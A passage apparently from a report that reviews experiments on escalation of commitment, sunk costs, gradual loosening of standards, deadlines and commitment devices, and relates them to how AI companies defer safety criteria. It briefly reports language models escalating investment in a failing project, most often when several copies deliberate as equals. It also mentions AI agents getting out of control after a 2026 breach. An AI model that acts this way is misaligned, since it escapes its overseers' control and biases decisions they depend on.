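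Even the effect of responsibility could come from people's beliefs about the divisions rather than a need to justify themselves. People who choose a division presumably think it has the better prospects, and they could favor it later because they still think so. People who inherit the choice may never have agreed with it.

Michał Białek, Michał Węgrzyn and Ethan Meyers, writing in Economics and Business Review (2021), found no effect of responsibility. They gave a Polish translation of the task to 425 people and analyzed 365, after removing those who had finished implausibly fast or slowly. These participants simply gave more money to the more successful division. Unlike Staw, the researchers did not ask participants to write a short justification of their first decision. If writing down reasons commits people to a choice, a log of deferrals could commit managers to their deferrals, because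 it asks them to write down their reasons. But the two experiments differ in too many other ways to show that the missing justification explains the different results.

Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993) had already found little sign of the effect in seven comparisons, involving 365 people, of decisions about advertising and product design. FORRT's public atlas of replications lists one failed replication and one mixed one in its entry *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, which does not include the 2025 study. Dhanda and colleagues also failed to replicate a later experiment in which people were keener to continue a losing bet if they had started it themselves and would learn how it ended. That experiment had suggested that people persist partly to avoid regret.

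Nearly all of this research uses imaginary money. *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* notes that almost no experiments have tested the effect of responsibility with real consequences. The effect could be stronger for a real executive than in a questionnaire, because the executive has a reputation to protect, or weaker, because the executive may lose a bonus or a job if the project fails.

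### Money already spent

A sunk cost is money, time or effort that nobody can recover. According to standard economic theory, it should not affect a decision, because it is the same whatever the person does next. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, tested this by asking students a series of short questions. In the best known, the student runs an airline that has spent $10 million on developing a plane invisible to radar. The project is 90% complete when another firm begins selling one that is faster and cheaper to run. Of 48 students, 41 said they should spend the last 10% of the research funds to finish the project. When a second group read that an employee had proposed starting such a project with the company's last $1 million of research funds, only 10 of 60 agreed.

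People were also more optimistic about a project that had already received money. When Arkes and Blumer asked new groups how likely the plane was to succeed financially, the average answer was 41% if the company had already invested and 34% if it had not. They could not tell whether the optimism led people to continue or followed from the decision to continue. If the optimism comes first, a manager in a safety review who estimates that a late safeguard needs "two more weeks" may be sincere and still be biased by the work already done.

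The researchers then described the same unfinished plane as an unrelated company's project. The share in favor of completing it fell from 85% to 64%, which suggests that the investment would affect an outside reviewer less, but still considerably. The researchers found no comparable difference on another question and drew no firm conclusion about personal involvement.

The ski trip question shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of a sunk cost. Students imagined that they had paid $100 for a ski trip to Michigan and $50 for one to Wisconsin, that they expected to enjoy Wisconsin more, and that both trips turned out to be on the same weekend. Of 61 students, 33 chose Michigan. But when other students imagined winning a free trip to one of the two places, and learned what each trip was worth, 44 of 86 still chose Michigan. Perhaps many students just took the higher price as a sign of a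 better trip, in which case the first result is weak evidence of a sunk cost effect. When 181 more students answered the paid version, in a test of whether economics courses helped, only about a third chose Michigan, and the courses made no detectable difference.

The plane question has a different problem, which is that the project had both received $10 million and was almost finished, so people may have chosen to continue because they like to finish things. *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* (Roth, Robbert and Straus, 2014) reports that several researchers think the literature badly confuses the effects of past investment and nearness to completion. An AI company that has nearly finished training a model faces both. If nearness to completion is the stronger influence, a gate just before release will be harder to enforce than one early in development, even if the company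 has already spent a great deal by the earlier date.

Arkes and Blumer also ran a months-long experiment with real money. They randomly charged buyers of theater season tickets the normal price of $15 or gave them a discount of $2 or $7. In the first half of the season, people who had paid full price used 4.1 tickets on average, and the discount groups used about 3.3. In the second half, the groups did not differ significantly. The sample was only 54 people, and the first-half difference was significant only in a one-sided test, which looks for a difference only in the predicted direction. A company's attachment to an expensive project might also weaken with time, although the company keeps spending on it, unlike a theatergoer, who pays once.

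Other attempts to find the sunk cost effect outside questionnaires have given mixed results. Roth and colleagues describe a large field experiment in Zambia by Ashraf and others, in which households paid different prices for a water purification solution but did not use it differently. In a computer game by Friedman and others, players paid to sail to an island and dig for treasure, and mostly ignored the cost of the voyage when deciding whether to keep digging. Białek and colleagues cite a study by Negrini, Riedl and Wibral in which the same participants showed the effect in hypothetical scenarios and the reverse in a task where they had to act. People who say in a questionnaire that they would continue may therefore behave differently when the choice is real.

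Arkes and Blumer thought that people continue because stopping would make earlier spending look wasteful. This part of their account has better support. Arkes explored people's dislike of waste in a 1996 set of studies, *The Psychology of Waste*, and *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste* successfully replicated two of the three studies it retested.

None of these tasks involves a safety criterion. Postponing a safety test usually means not spending money, so the sunk cost effect applies only indirectly, through what has already been invested in the project the test would delay. The effect could even favor safety. A company that has spent heavily on a new security system may insist on using it, and a team that has spent months preparing an evaluation may resist skipping it.

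### Which causes survive when the studies are combined

After more than 35 years of research on escalation, *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) combined the results of many studies to estimate the average effect of each proposed cause. This meta-analysis found that personal responsibility and sunk costs were both associated with greater persistence on average. Any such average may leave out small studies that found nothing, because journals have tended to prefer positive results. The paper also predates the two large replications of Staw's experiment.

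Roth and colleagues combined 98 estimates of the sunk cost effect published between 1976 and 2013. They separated decisions about using something already paid for, like the theater tickets, from decisions about continuing to fund a project. They found clear evidence of the effect overall, but its size and what influenced it depended on the type of decision. In decisions about use, the effect weakened over time. It was stronger among young people and students, who make up most of the volunteers in this field, so experiments on students may overstate how much it affects a board of experienced directors. Familiarity with economics did not reliably reduce the effect, so there is little reason to expect financial training alone to protect a company.

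The average effect and the failed replications are compatible, because sunk costs and responsibility seem to matter in some settings, by modest amounts. Researchers cannot yet predict well which settings those are, so escalation cannot be assumed to explain every slipped criterion.

### When persistence is reasonable

A bad result does not prove that a project is failing. Michael Bowen argued in 1987 that many people in escalation experiments face a dilemma rather than make an error, because the feedback is ambiguous. In Staw's task, five bad years might mean that a division is hopeless or that it needs more money. Arkes and Blumer discuss a simpler case, which they credit to Northcraft and Wolf. Someone who has waited a long time for a bus may be right to keep waiting, because the bus is getting closer.

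Suppose a manager thinks there is a 70% chance that a team can build a planned safeguard. A team that can build it misses a monthly target 40% of the time, and one that can't misses it 80% of the time. The manager should lower the estimate to 54% after one miss, 37% after two, and 23% after three. If the safeguard is worth pursuing whenever the chance is above 30%, the manager should grant two extensions and refuse a third. An observer who saw only the two extensions could easily mistake them for escalation.

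The example also suggests that a manager who is learning from the misses becomes less confident with each one, while one who is escalating commitment keeps the same estimate or finds a new reason to raise it. A company could check which is happening by requiring managers to state the probability of success every time they ask for more time.

People can also learn to persist from experience, without calculating anything. *A learning-based explanation of escalation of commitment, sunk cost, and entrapment* reports an experiment in which participants invested in a stock in two phases. In the first phase, some had an irregular mix of losses and returns, some had a regular pattern, and some had returns every time. In the second phase, everyone lost money every time. Only the participants with the irregular history kept investing and raised their stakes.

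This makes sense if people compare new losses with what they are used to. An investor who has always made money notices at once when that changes. For one who has won at random about half the time, four losses in a row are unlucky but not extraordinary, with a 1 in 16 chance. Safety work probably resembles the irregular history more than the others, since extended deadlines sometimes pay off. A team that has rescued several late projects with a few extra weeks has good reason to ask for them again, and will be slow to notice when more time won't help.

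Ambiguity cannot explain all of this persistence. Arkes and Blumer told students plainly that the competing plane was faster and cheaper, and most still wanted to finish their own. The students may have imagined some other use for it, though nothing in the question suggested one.

### Small steps and sudden jumps

Research on gradual change is more relevant to the erosion of safety criteria because it concerns how standards loosen. In *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed* (2009), Francesca Gino and Max Bazerman asked volunteers to catch cheating. In the main task, volunteers reviewed another person's estimates of the money in jars of pennies. The estimates either crept upward from round to round or stayed reasonable for several rounds and then jumped to the inflated level. Reviewers accepted inflated estimates more often when the inflation had been gradual. Across four studies, Gino and Bazerman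 attributed at least part of this effect to reviewers failing to notice the change.

This supports the assumption, used in the arithmetic of 4% cuts, that a reviewer who compares each version with the last can approve a large total change. The result probably applies more to weakened evidence than to postponed dates. The reviewers could only guess at the amount in a jar, and a safety panel similarly has to judge whether a risk is "sufficiently" low, whereas a date is exact.

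The penny-jar paper's findings also need independent confirmation before a claim about how reviewers miss gradual change relies heavily on them. Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after finding research misconduct in four other papers. She denies committing misconduct.

In *The Slippery Slope* (2015), David Welsh, Lisa Ordóñez and colleagues studied people's own dishonesty rather than their tolerance of other people's. Volunteers completed several rounds of a task in which they could cheat for money. Those whose temptations grew from small to large were more likely to cheat in the end than those who faced the large temptation suddenly. The researchers found that the gradual increase made it easier for people to rationalize their cheating, a process psychologists call moral disengagement.

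Nils Köbis and colleagues found the opposite in *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (2017). Their participants competed for a contract and could gain an unfair advantage by bribing the official who awarded it. Across four experiments, participants were more likely to engage in severe bribery when they could do so immediately than when they reached it through milder forms. The payoffs were the same, so a larger reward for the sudden bribe can't explain the difference. The researchers concluded that people sometimes become corrupt abruptly, which they compared to going over a "steep cliff".

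| Experiment | Decision | What changed gradually | Where the serious breach was more common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gino and Bazerman | Whether to approve someone else's estimate | The size of the inflation | Gradual path |
| Welsh and colleagues | Whether to cheat | The reward for cheating | Gradual path |
| Köbis and colleagues | Whether to bribe an official | The severity of the bribe | Sudden opportunity |

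Differences between the tasks may explain the conflict. A reviewer of penny jars can honestly miss a small change, but a person who bribes an official knows they are doing it. In the bribery game, a person on the gradual path also has to do something wrong more than once to reach the severe act, and can reconsider each time. One large bribe may be easier to excuse as an exception than a habit of small ones. Unlike the bribery game, the cheating task gave people a new reason to continue at each step, because the reward kept growing.

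This suggests that slow change to a safety criterion is most dangerous when the people approving it don't realize how far it has gone, or can describe each step as harmless. When everyone understands that a change breaks a promise, it may well happen all at once. Anthropic's record includes both patterns. The company changed its threshold for automated AI research through a series of clarifications, but removed its commitment to pause in a single rewrite that it announced openly.

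All three sets of experiments also differ from a company's decisions in that the participants were doing or overlooking something they could recognize as dishonest. A manager who approves a two-week extension normally believes it is legitimate, and is often right. The guilt that stops some people from cheating may therefore be absent, which would make gradual loosening easier than in the laboratory. On the other hand, a company has written records and several reviewers, which the volunteers in the penny-jar experiment lacked, and these could make loosening harder.

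### Lucky escapes

A near miss is an event that could easily have ended in disaster but did not. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, tested whether people learn from such events. They asked students, NASA staff and space industry contractors to assess a fictional manager in charge of an unmanned spacecraft. Under time pressure, the manager had not investigated a possible design flaw and had skipped a review by other experts.

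Each participant read one of three endings. In the first, the mission went well. In the second, the flaw caused a problem after launch, but the spacecraft happened to be facing the sun at an angle that saved the mission. In the third, the same problem occurred, but the spacecraft happened to be at a different angle and the mission failed. The manager's decisions were identical in all three. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the lucky escape as after the trouble-free success, and much lower after the failure.

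The middle ending should have worried them, because the flaw was real and the skipped review might have found it. People with professional experience of space missions made the same mistake as students, which makes this result easier to apply to expert organizations than most research on escalation. The result also suggests that deferrals can spread when a company promotes managers who skip a check and get lucky, because other managers will conclude that the check does not matter.

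Dillon and Tinsley also had people decide whether to drive a rover on Mars through bad weather. Those who knew that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed were more willing to drive on. Harmless storms can be real evidence of safety, so someone who doesn't know whether a storm is dangerous should worry somewhat less after several of them. But they are weak evidence about rare disasters. If every exception to a safety rule carries a 5% chance of a serious accident, there is still about a 60% chance that ten in a row will pass without one. The normalization of deviance, a sociological theory about such reasoning at NASA, is based on accident investigations, not experiments.

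A near miss can also make people more careful. In later research with Matthew Cronin, Tinsley and Dillon found that people relax if they interpret the event as a disaster that was avoided, but take more precautions if they interpret it as one that almost happened. This may be why OpenAI restricted its research after the Hugging Face breach in July 2026, since by then it was clear that its agents could get out of control. The greater danger may be an event that looks like proof that the safeguards work, such as a model attempting something harmful and failing only because it lacked the skill.

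The participants in these experiments judged written scenarios and would not suffer from the outcome. The experiments show how an individual interprets a single event, but an organization can require staff to report near misses and ask someone else to interpret them. It may not do so after a success.

### Safe and unsafe choices in a race

Most experiments on persistence leave out competition, which is a large part of how AI companies explain their policies. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) put 338 online participants into two-player races. Each player represented a company developing a technology and chose "Safe" or "Unsafe" development in every round. A Safe choice moved the player forward 1 step, while an Unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps and earned more money immediately. The race lasted at least five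 rounds, with a 20% chance of ending in each further round. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, which the two players shared if they tied.

The winner, or a player who tied for first, could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the task. The probability of a setback grew in proportion to the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. People did not act more safely with a maximum of 90% than with 60%, although the researchers had preregistered the prediction that they would. People's general willingness to take risks, which the researchers measured beforehand with a choice among gambles, also did not predict how often they chose Unsafe.

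The rules of the game help explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, two players who always choose Safe earn 9 points each and split the prize, for a total of 59 each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player finishes half a step ahead and wins the whole prize. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, one Unsafe choice out of nine adds only a 10% chance of a setback, and the player's expected total rises to about 99. The rival then has the same reason to choose Unsafe twice, as in the two-firm spiral. The risk of each unsafe step looks small compared with the prize, but a player who takes all of them will probably lose everything.

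After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that players tended to follow their rivals' choices. For a player who was level in the race and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. Players who had chosen Unsafe in the first round were also more likely to do so later, although this association was only marginally significant in the fullest analysis.

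The evidence is weaker for the finding in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. When a player had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated effect of being behind was slightly in the opposite direction. The researchers caution that all these patterns are associations. The patterns also came from exploratory analysis, so a new experiment would have to confirm them.

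Fernández Domingos and Han then built a model in which successful strategies spread through a population. With a maximum risk of 10%, always choosing Unsafe did best. At 60%, the best strategy was to start with Unsafe and then copy the rival, and at 90% it was to start with Safe and then copy the rival. The version that best matched the participants' behavior needed a lot of randomness, so the model is only a possible explanation of the data.

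Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how people would have behaved without one. A setback also harmed only the player who had taken the risk. An AI company may impose much of its risk on outsiders, which gives it less of a selfish reason for restraint, though some people are more careful with other people's safety than with their own money. Real companies can also negotiate, and may face regulators and journalists. The tendency to respond to what a rival has just done probably does transfer to real companies, which supports the concern about safety criteria that refer to competitors. The same tendency could help safety if companies copied each other's precautions, as both of the copying strategies would.

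### Escalation by language models

AI systems do a growing share of the work at AI companies, so it matters whether they share these habits. In *Getting Out of the Big-Muddy*, Emilio Barkett, Olivia Long and Paul Kröger (2025) gave language models a two-stage investment task like Staw's in 6,500 trials. In 4,000 of them, a model acted alone as an investor or advised one. The model usually moved money away from the failing division and showed little sign of escalation.

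Several copies of a model escalated in 99% of trials when they discussed the decision as equals, but in only 46% when one had authority over another. In another 2,000 trials, the researchers described a decision-maker under heavy personal and organizational pressure, and the models allocated an average of 69% of the money to the failing division.

These percentages may not hold for AI systems in general. Running thousands of trials on the same model is more like asking one person thousands of times than asking thousands of people, and the models of 2025 are far behind those of late 2026. The pressure scenario may also have led the models to act out a familiar story about a desperate executive. But the contrast between the conditions is still useful, because the setting changed while the task stayed much the same. A company that tested one AI agent alone and found its judgment sound would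 not know how a committee of such agents would decide whether to extend a deadline.

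## Experiments on stopping rules, deadlines and penalties

If people tend to persist with failing projects, an organization can bind them in advance or give the decision to someone else. Researchers have tested both remedies, as well as budgets, deadlines and financial penalties.

### Stopping rules for a failing product

The experiment that most closely resembles a gate decision comes from marketing research. Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997), in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, asked senior executives to manage the launch of an imaginary product. The executives later received bad results and had to decide whether to withdraw it. They showed a strong bias toward continuing.

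The researchers then tried five remedies. They drew some executives' attention to the uncertainty and the possible bad outcomes, and others' to what the company could earn by using the money elsewhere. Some executives accepted a stopping rule at launch that somebody else had written, while others wrote their own. In the last version, a new person decided whether to stop. Better information and self-written rules did little to reduce the bias. The rule from somebody else and the change of decision-maker worked best, according to a summary by Pala, Vriens and Vennix in *Effects of causal loop diagrams on escalating commitment*.

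*Stuck in the Past* (Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin, 2006) reports that in the 1997 experiments, between 45% and 100% of managers continued with the product, depending on the condition, but all 20 academic experts who saw the financial information chose to stop. The experts had no history with the product, but they may also have been better at this kind of analysis, so the comparison does not isolate the value of a fresh view. The article also reports that 27 of 41 managers in a control condition stopped, which would mean that only 34% continued. This is below the reported minimum of 45%, so neither figure is a safe baseline for judging how much each remedy helped.

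Some executives ignored the stopping rule they had written, and faced no penalty for doing so. A rule set by somebody else worked better, for at least two possible reasons. People may feel free to revise their own rule but not another person's, or they may write a lenient rule because they expect the product to succeed. Either would be a concern for AI companies, which write most of their own thresholds.

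Even a rule set by someone else can fail if the result falls just short of it. Liang (2021), in *The goal is attainable*, gave business students a similar case about a truck valve company. Some students read that the new product had to hold at least 25% of the market. Its share was 25.25% after one year and 23.75% after two. Liang then repeated the test with a product that did much worse, with a 9.5% share against a required minimum of 10%. The table gives the percentage of students who continued with the product.

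| Product's market share | Who decided | With a minimum | Without a minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23.75% (minimum 25%) | The person who had launched it | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| 23.75% (minimum 25%) | Someone new | 68.8% | 35.5% |
| 9.5% (minimum 10%) | The person who had launched it | 65% | 60% |
| 9.5% (minimum 10%) | Someone new | 56% | 25% |

The rule made new decision-makers about twice as likely to continue, but made no clear difference to people who had launched the product themselves. In the 10% version, most students kept the project going even though the instructions said the company should end it if its share fell below the minimum.

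Liang argues that a stopping rule can turn into a target, because the minimum is easier to reach than the company's original sales goal and people become keener to continue when a target is close. Students with the 25% rule did rate the results as less negative and the goal as more attainable. But they may also have reasonably inferred from the rule that the company would be satisfied with 25%, which would make 23.75% look nearly good enough. Students without a minimum could compare the result only with the much higher original forecast.

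Both products missed the minimum by 5% of its value, so the study does not show how people would react to a larger shortfall. The small shortfall may explain some of the difference from the 1997 results. It also suggests that a safety criterion needs an instruction for narrow failures. Staff may treat a model that almost passes a release test as almost ready, even though the same score might have alarmed them without a pass mark.

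### Handing the decision to someone new

A new decision-maker has no earlier choice to defend, and Biyalogorsky and colleagues tested whether this is what matters. Their 142 participants, mostly business students and some midlevel managers, worked on the valve company's plan to invest $2.5 million in a new product. In the scenario, some made the launch decision themselves and expected to reach senior management faster if the product succeeded. The others gave their opinions anonymously to a boss, who made the decision. They then spent two years on a different project before returning to help reassess the product.

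Everyone learned that an unfixable production problem had left the product with a smaller market share than expected, and that the company would gain more by selling the equipment than it could expect from continuing. Still, 68 of the 130 people in the final analysis chose to continue.

The researchers concluded that people's earlier beliefs, rather than their involvement in the launch, were the main cause. People who started out optimistic gave too much weight to their first opinion, even when somebody else had made the decision. If so, replacing the manager with a colleague who always liked the project would achieve little. The replacement should ideally have no earlier opinion of it.

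However, the evidence against an effect of involvement is weaker than this conclusion suggests. When the analysis left out people's current beliefs about the product, those who had made the launch decision had about 2.3 times the odds of continuing. Accounting for those beliefs lowered the estimate only to about 2.2. It was no longer statistically significant, but mostly because it was less precise. The safest reading is that a new decision-maker should have neither made nor supported the original choice.

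Tests in real organizations have found that replacing the decision-maker helps only partly. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan (1989) found conditional support for the approach in a working organization. *Banking on Commitment* (McNamara, Moon and Bromiley, 2002) examined commercial loans at a bank that monitored its lenders more closely and could bring in other people when a borrower's credit risk got worse. Biyalogorsky and colleagues cite this study as evidence that changing the decision-maker reduced escalation but did not eliminate it.

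McNamara and colleagues also found an unintended effect, which was that lenders became reluctant to move a borrower into a riskier category when that would trigger this extra scrutiny. Anthropic's supporters made a similar argument against its old commitment to pause, and the bank's records are stronger evidence for that argument than Anthropic's few decisions. The records also suggest that having someone other than the lender assign the risk category could help.

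*Do We Really Need to Change the Decision Maker?* (Boulding, Guha and Staelin, 2017) questions whether a project needs a new decision-maker, as is usually advised, if it is a real option, meaning that the company invests early so that it can decide later whether to go further. A staged AI release might fit this description if the company really treats the later stages as undecided.

### Accountability, minimum targets and better information

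Replacing people is expensive, so Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw looked for ways to improve the decisions of those already in charge. In 1992 they compared six techniques for making people less attached to a failing investment. Three of them reduced the amount of money people put in after bad news:

- Participants set minimum targets in advance and understood that missing them would lead to a change of policy.
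- Participants expected the researchers to judge how well they made the decision.
- The researchers reduced participants' worry about having to justify a failure, to themselves or others.

Asking people to list the advantages and disadvantages of each option did not help. Pala and colleagues report that people became more committed if they expected to answer for the outcome of their original investment. A manager who fears blame for a bad outcome has more reason to keep trying to rescue the project than one who will be judged on the quality of the decision.

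The result for minimum targets seems to conflict with the weak effect of self-written rules in the 1997 experiment. This may be because Simonson and Staw measured how much money people invested, whereas the executives had to choose between continuing and stopping. A target could make someone spend less on a project without making them end it. This difference matters for safety criteria because a company can slow down a dangerous activity without meeting the condition for continuing it.

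FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* reports that Schulz-Hardt and colleagues failed to replicate the accountability results in 2021. They first followed the original materials and procedure as closely as they could. When they found no effect, they ran a second experiment with a stronger form of accountability, and still could not reproduce the original findings. FORRT lists no replication of the other techniques. Judging managers by how they decide may still make sense, since luck influences outcomes, but we can't assume that this alone will make them willing to stop.

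The claim that reducing the threat of failure reduces escalation also needs better evidence. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan tested the related idea of lowering the risk that the project would fail, and found that this did not reduce escalation in their organization.

Pala and colleagues had more success with information than the 1997 researchers did. They asked students to invest up to €1 million in a discounting strategy for a supermarket chain. The students planned to invest about €760,000 on average, and then learned that the strategy was doing badly. Some received only this news, while others also received either a list of factors affecting the business or a causal loop diagram, which shows how such factors influence one another.

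Students without an aid still invested about €624,000 on average, compared with €489,000 for those with the list and €433,000 for those with the diagram. The overall difference between the three groups fell just short of statistical significance. The diagram took more work to produce than the list, but the two groups' investments did not clearly differ. A safety panel could therefore start with a short list of what would have to be true for an extension to succeed. The students kept a large part of their investment even with an aid, so the panel would still need a gate.

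### Budgets that stop people too early

Remedies for persisting too long can make people stop too early. In *Escalation and De-escalation of Commitment in Response to Sunk Costs* (1995), Chip Heath argued that people often set a mental budget for a project, track their spending against it, and stop when they are about to exceed it, even if the next payment would be worth making. He found that people persisted too long mainly when they had not set a budget or when expenses were hard to track.

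Suppose a company values a new safeguard at 100 and budgets 100 to build it. After spending 80, the team discovers that it needs another 40. The company should finish, because spending another 40 would get it a safeguard worth 100. But the total cost would be 120, so a manager who follows the budget will stop. That manager is making the opposite mistake from someone who continues because of the 80 already spent.

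It therefore matters what a company limits. A firm limit on spending for a safeguard could lead the company to abandon something valuable. With a limit on the risky activity, or on the total number of weeks by which staff may postpone a criterion, the project is what might be stopped too early. That may be acceptable, since stopping a safe project loses the company money, while continuing a dangerous one may harm other people.

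Weeks are also easy to count, so Heath's results give some support to the four-week limit on deferral discussed with the models of commitment and flexibility, although his participants were making investments rather than safety decisions. The results also suggest that if managers can't easily track a form of deferral, such as accepting less convincing evidence, they may exceed any sensible limit on it without noticing. A strict limit on weeks would then encourage them to lower the standard of evidence instead of asking for more time.

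### Evenly spaced, self-chosen and final deadlines

Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch (2002) tested different kinds of deadlines in *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance*. In their first study, 99 professionals taking an executive course at MIT had to write three short papers. One class had evenly spaced deadlines. Students in the other class chose their own dates at the start and could not change them. In both classes, each day late took 1% off the paper's grade.

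A student who never procrastinated would have chosen the last day of the course as the deadline for all three papers, because an earlier deadline brought no reward and the student could still finish early. Many students chose earlier dates anyway, apparently because they expected to procrastinate and wanted to bind themselves. The class whose teacher set evenly spaced deadlines still had a higher average grade, about 89 compared with about 86 for the class that chose its own. The researchers compared two existing classes rather than assigning each student at random, so other differences between the classes may have contributed.

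Ariely and Wertenbroch's second study avoided this problem by randomly assigning 60 students to different deadlines for proofreading three texts over three weeks. The students earned 10 cents for each error they found and lost $1 for each day they were late. Those with evenly spaced deadlines found the most errors and were late the least. Those with a single deadline at the end did worst, and those who chose their own dates were in between.

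This became a popular argument for dividing large tasks into smaller ones with separate deadlines, but later experiments have been less encouraging. Burger, Charness and Lynham (2011), in *Field and Online Experiments on Self-Control*, paid students to study for 75 hours over five weeks. They also gave some students weekly targets, which did not make them more likely to complete the 75 hours.

Bisin and Hyndman ran a field experiment with students who had to complete a set of tasks. Many students wanted to set themselves deadlines, but the deadlines did not appear to increase the share of tasks they completed. The fact that people want a commitment is therefore not good evidence that it works. An AI company that publishes dated goals may sincerely want the discipline and still get little of it.

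The drawbacks of extra deadlines may be part of the explanation. Each deadline is another chance to fail, and someone who misses an early one may give up on the whole task. A fixed schedule also prevents people from moving work to a more convenient week. The benefit of regular work may have outweighed these drawbacks in Ariely and Wertenbroch's studies, but apparently not in the study-hours experiment.

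A long deadline can also make a task seem less urgent. *Procrastination and the Non-Monotonic Effect of Deadlines on Task Completion* (Knowles et al., 2022) describes an experiment in which people in New Zealand were invited to complete an online survey that would earn a donation for charity. The response rate was highest with no deadline, lower with a one-week deadline and lowest with a one-month deadline. The paper suggests that a month gave people permission to wait, and that some then forgot. A safety team is unlikely to forget an important obligation entirely, but a manager who allows six months for a two-week task may also signal that it can wait.

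Students at MIT could not move a deadline once it was set, and somebody else penalized them for missing it. Many corporate goals lack both features. Anthropic, for example, could move the date of its security prototype itself and faced no fixed penalty. The MIT results are therefore weak evidence about deadlines of that kind, even if spacing deadlines evenly does help.

### Penalties large enough to matter

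In a deposit contract, people put their own money at risk. In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (2010), Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman tested one with smokers in the Philippines. A bank offered them a savings account that paid no interest. After six months, they took a urine test for nicotine and a related chemical. The bank returned their money if they passed and gave it to charity if they failed.

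Only 11% of the smokers who received the offer signed a contract. Signers had deposited about $11 on average by the end, roughly 20% of a month's income. The researchers compared everyone who had received the offer, including those who turned it down, with a randomly chosen control group. The offer group was 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test after six months, and the effect persisted in a surprise test after a year, when no money was at stake.

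The 3-point gain is an average that includes the 89% who refused the contract. If the offer affected only the people who signed, it must have raised their chance of passing by about 27 points (3 divided by 0.11). About two-thirds of those who signed still failed and lost their deposits, even though the contract was one of the more effective commitment devices that researchers have tested in the field.

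For *When Commitment Fails*, Anett John (2020) worked with a bank in the Philippines that offered low-income customers a savings plan with regular installments. Customers who joined chose the penalty they would pay for abandoning the plan. About 27% of those who received the offer accepted. The offer increased savings on average, but 55% of those who accepted defaulted, paying a penalty without completing their plan.

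John's data are consistent with customers having chosen penalties that were too small. A weak penalty can leave someone worse off than either a strong one or none at all. Suppose that breaking the plan feels worth 20 to a customer when tempted. With no penalty, the customer breaks the plan. With a penalty of 10, the customer still breaks it and also loses 10. With a penalty of 30, the customer keeps to the plan and pays nothing.

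A company could make the same mistake by publicly promising to publish an explanation whenever it postpones a safety test. It may find this mildly embarrassing but still much prefer it to delaying a product, so it would postpone the test and publish the explanation. Unlike a savings penalty, the promise would at least give outsiders information, but it would not make the test happen on time. The fines under California's SB 53 may likewise be too small compared with the cost of delaying a product.

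In most of the investment experiments, people could override the rule without penalty, so the researchers were testing only whether people would follow a rule voluntarily. Deposit contracts test whether a rule works when people lose money for breaking it.

| Design | What was fixed in advance | Who could override it | Cost of overriding | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product stopping rule (Boulding, Morgan and Staelin) | When to withdraw the product | The executive deciding | None | A rule from somebody else helped more than a self-written one |
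| Minimum market share (Liang) | The lowest acceptable share | The student deciding | None | Most continued after a narrow miss |
| Minimum targets (Simonson and Staw) | Results that would trigger a change of policy | The investor | None | People invested less |
| Mental budget (Heath) | A spending limit | The investor | None | People stopped, sometimes too early |
| Course deadlines (Ariely and Wertenbroch) | Three submission dates | Nobody could move them, but students could be late | 1% of the grade per day | Higher grades with evenly spaced dates |
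| Smoking deposit (Giné and colleagues) | A nicotine test after six months | The smoker, by smoking | The whole deposit | More people quit, but most who signed failed |
| Savings plan (John) | Regular installments | The saver, by not paying | A penalty the saver had chosen | 55% defaulted |

A person who wants to override a safety gate may need someone else's permission, which none of these experiments required. The experiments with new decision-makers come closest, but they replaced one decision-maker with another instead of requiring the two to agree, so they cannot show how well an outside reviewer's veto would work.

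### Who chooses to be bound

Few people also want strong commitments. Scott Halpern and colleagues (2015) measured this in *Randomized Trial of Four Financial-Incentive Programs for Smoking Cessation*, with 2,538 participants in the United States. Some were offered about $800 for quitting. Others were offered $650 plus the return of a $150 deposit of their own money, which they would lose if they failed. Of those assigned to the reward programs, 90% agreed to take part, compared with 13.7% of those assigned to the deposit programs.

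Because so few people accepted the deposit, it led fewer people to quit overall than the reward did. After six months, 15.7% of everyone assigned to a reward program had quit, compared with 10.2% of those assigned to a deposit program and 6% of those given only the usual help. But among people who would have accepted either program, the researchers estimated that the deposit produced a quit rate about 13 percentage points higher than the reward.

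The people who refuse may be those who need a commitment most. Some, like the naifs in O'Donoghue and Rabin's model, don't expect to be tempted. Others expect to fail even with a contract, and refuse because it would only cost them money. John found signs of this second group in the savings experiment. Customers who seemed prone to temptation and aware of it were less likely to accept, perhaps because they recognized that the commitment was too weak to help them.

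Other evidence is more hopeful. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin offered bank customers in the Philippines an account that blocked withdrawals until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. About 28% accepted. Women whose survey answers suggested they were more impatient about the present than about the future were more likely to accept, which suggests that the account appealed to people it could help. It did not penalize people for failing to save, so those who expected to struggle risked less by accepting.

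People may also learn which commitments help them. In *Self-Control at Work* (2015), Supreet Kaur, Michael Kremer and Sendhil Mullainathan followed data entry workers for a year. The workers could choose a contract that paid them less if they missed a target and nothing extra if they reached it. Some chose it, and the offer increased output. The increase was larger for workers whose effort rose most as payday approached, a sign of trouble with self-control. This relationship grew stronger with experience. These workers had many chances to compare contracts and quickly saw the effect on their pay, whereas a company deciding whether to halt development of a dangerous model will have few similar cases to learn from.

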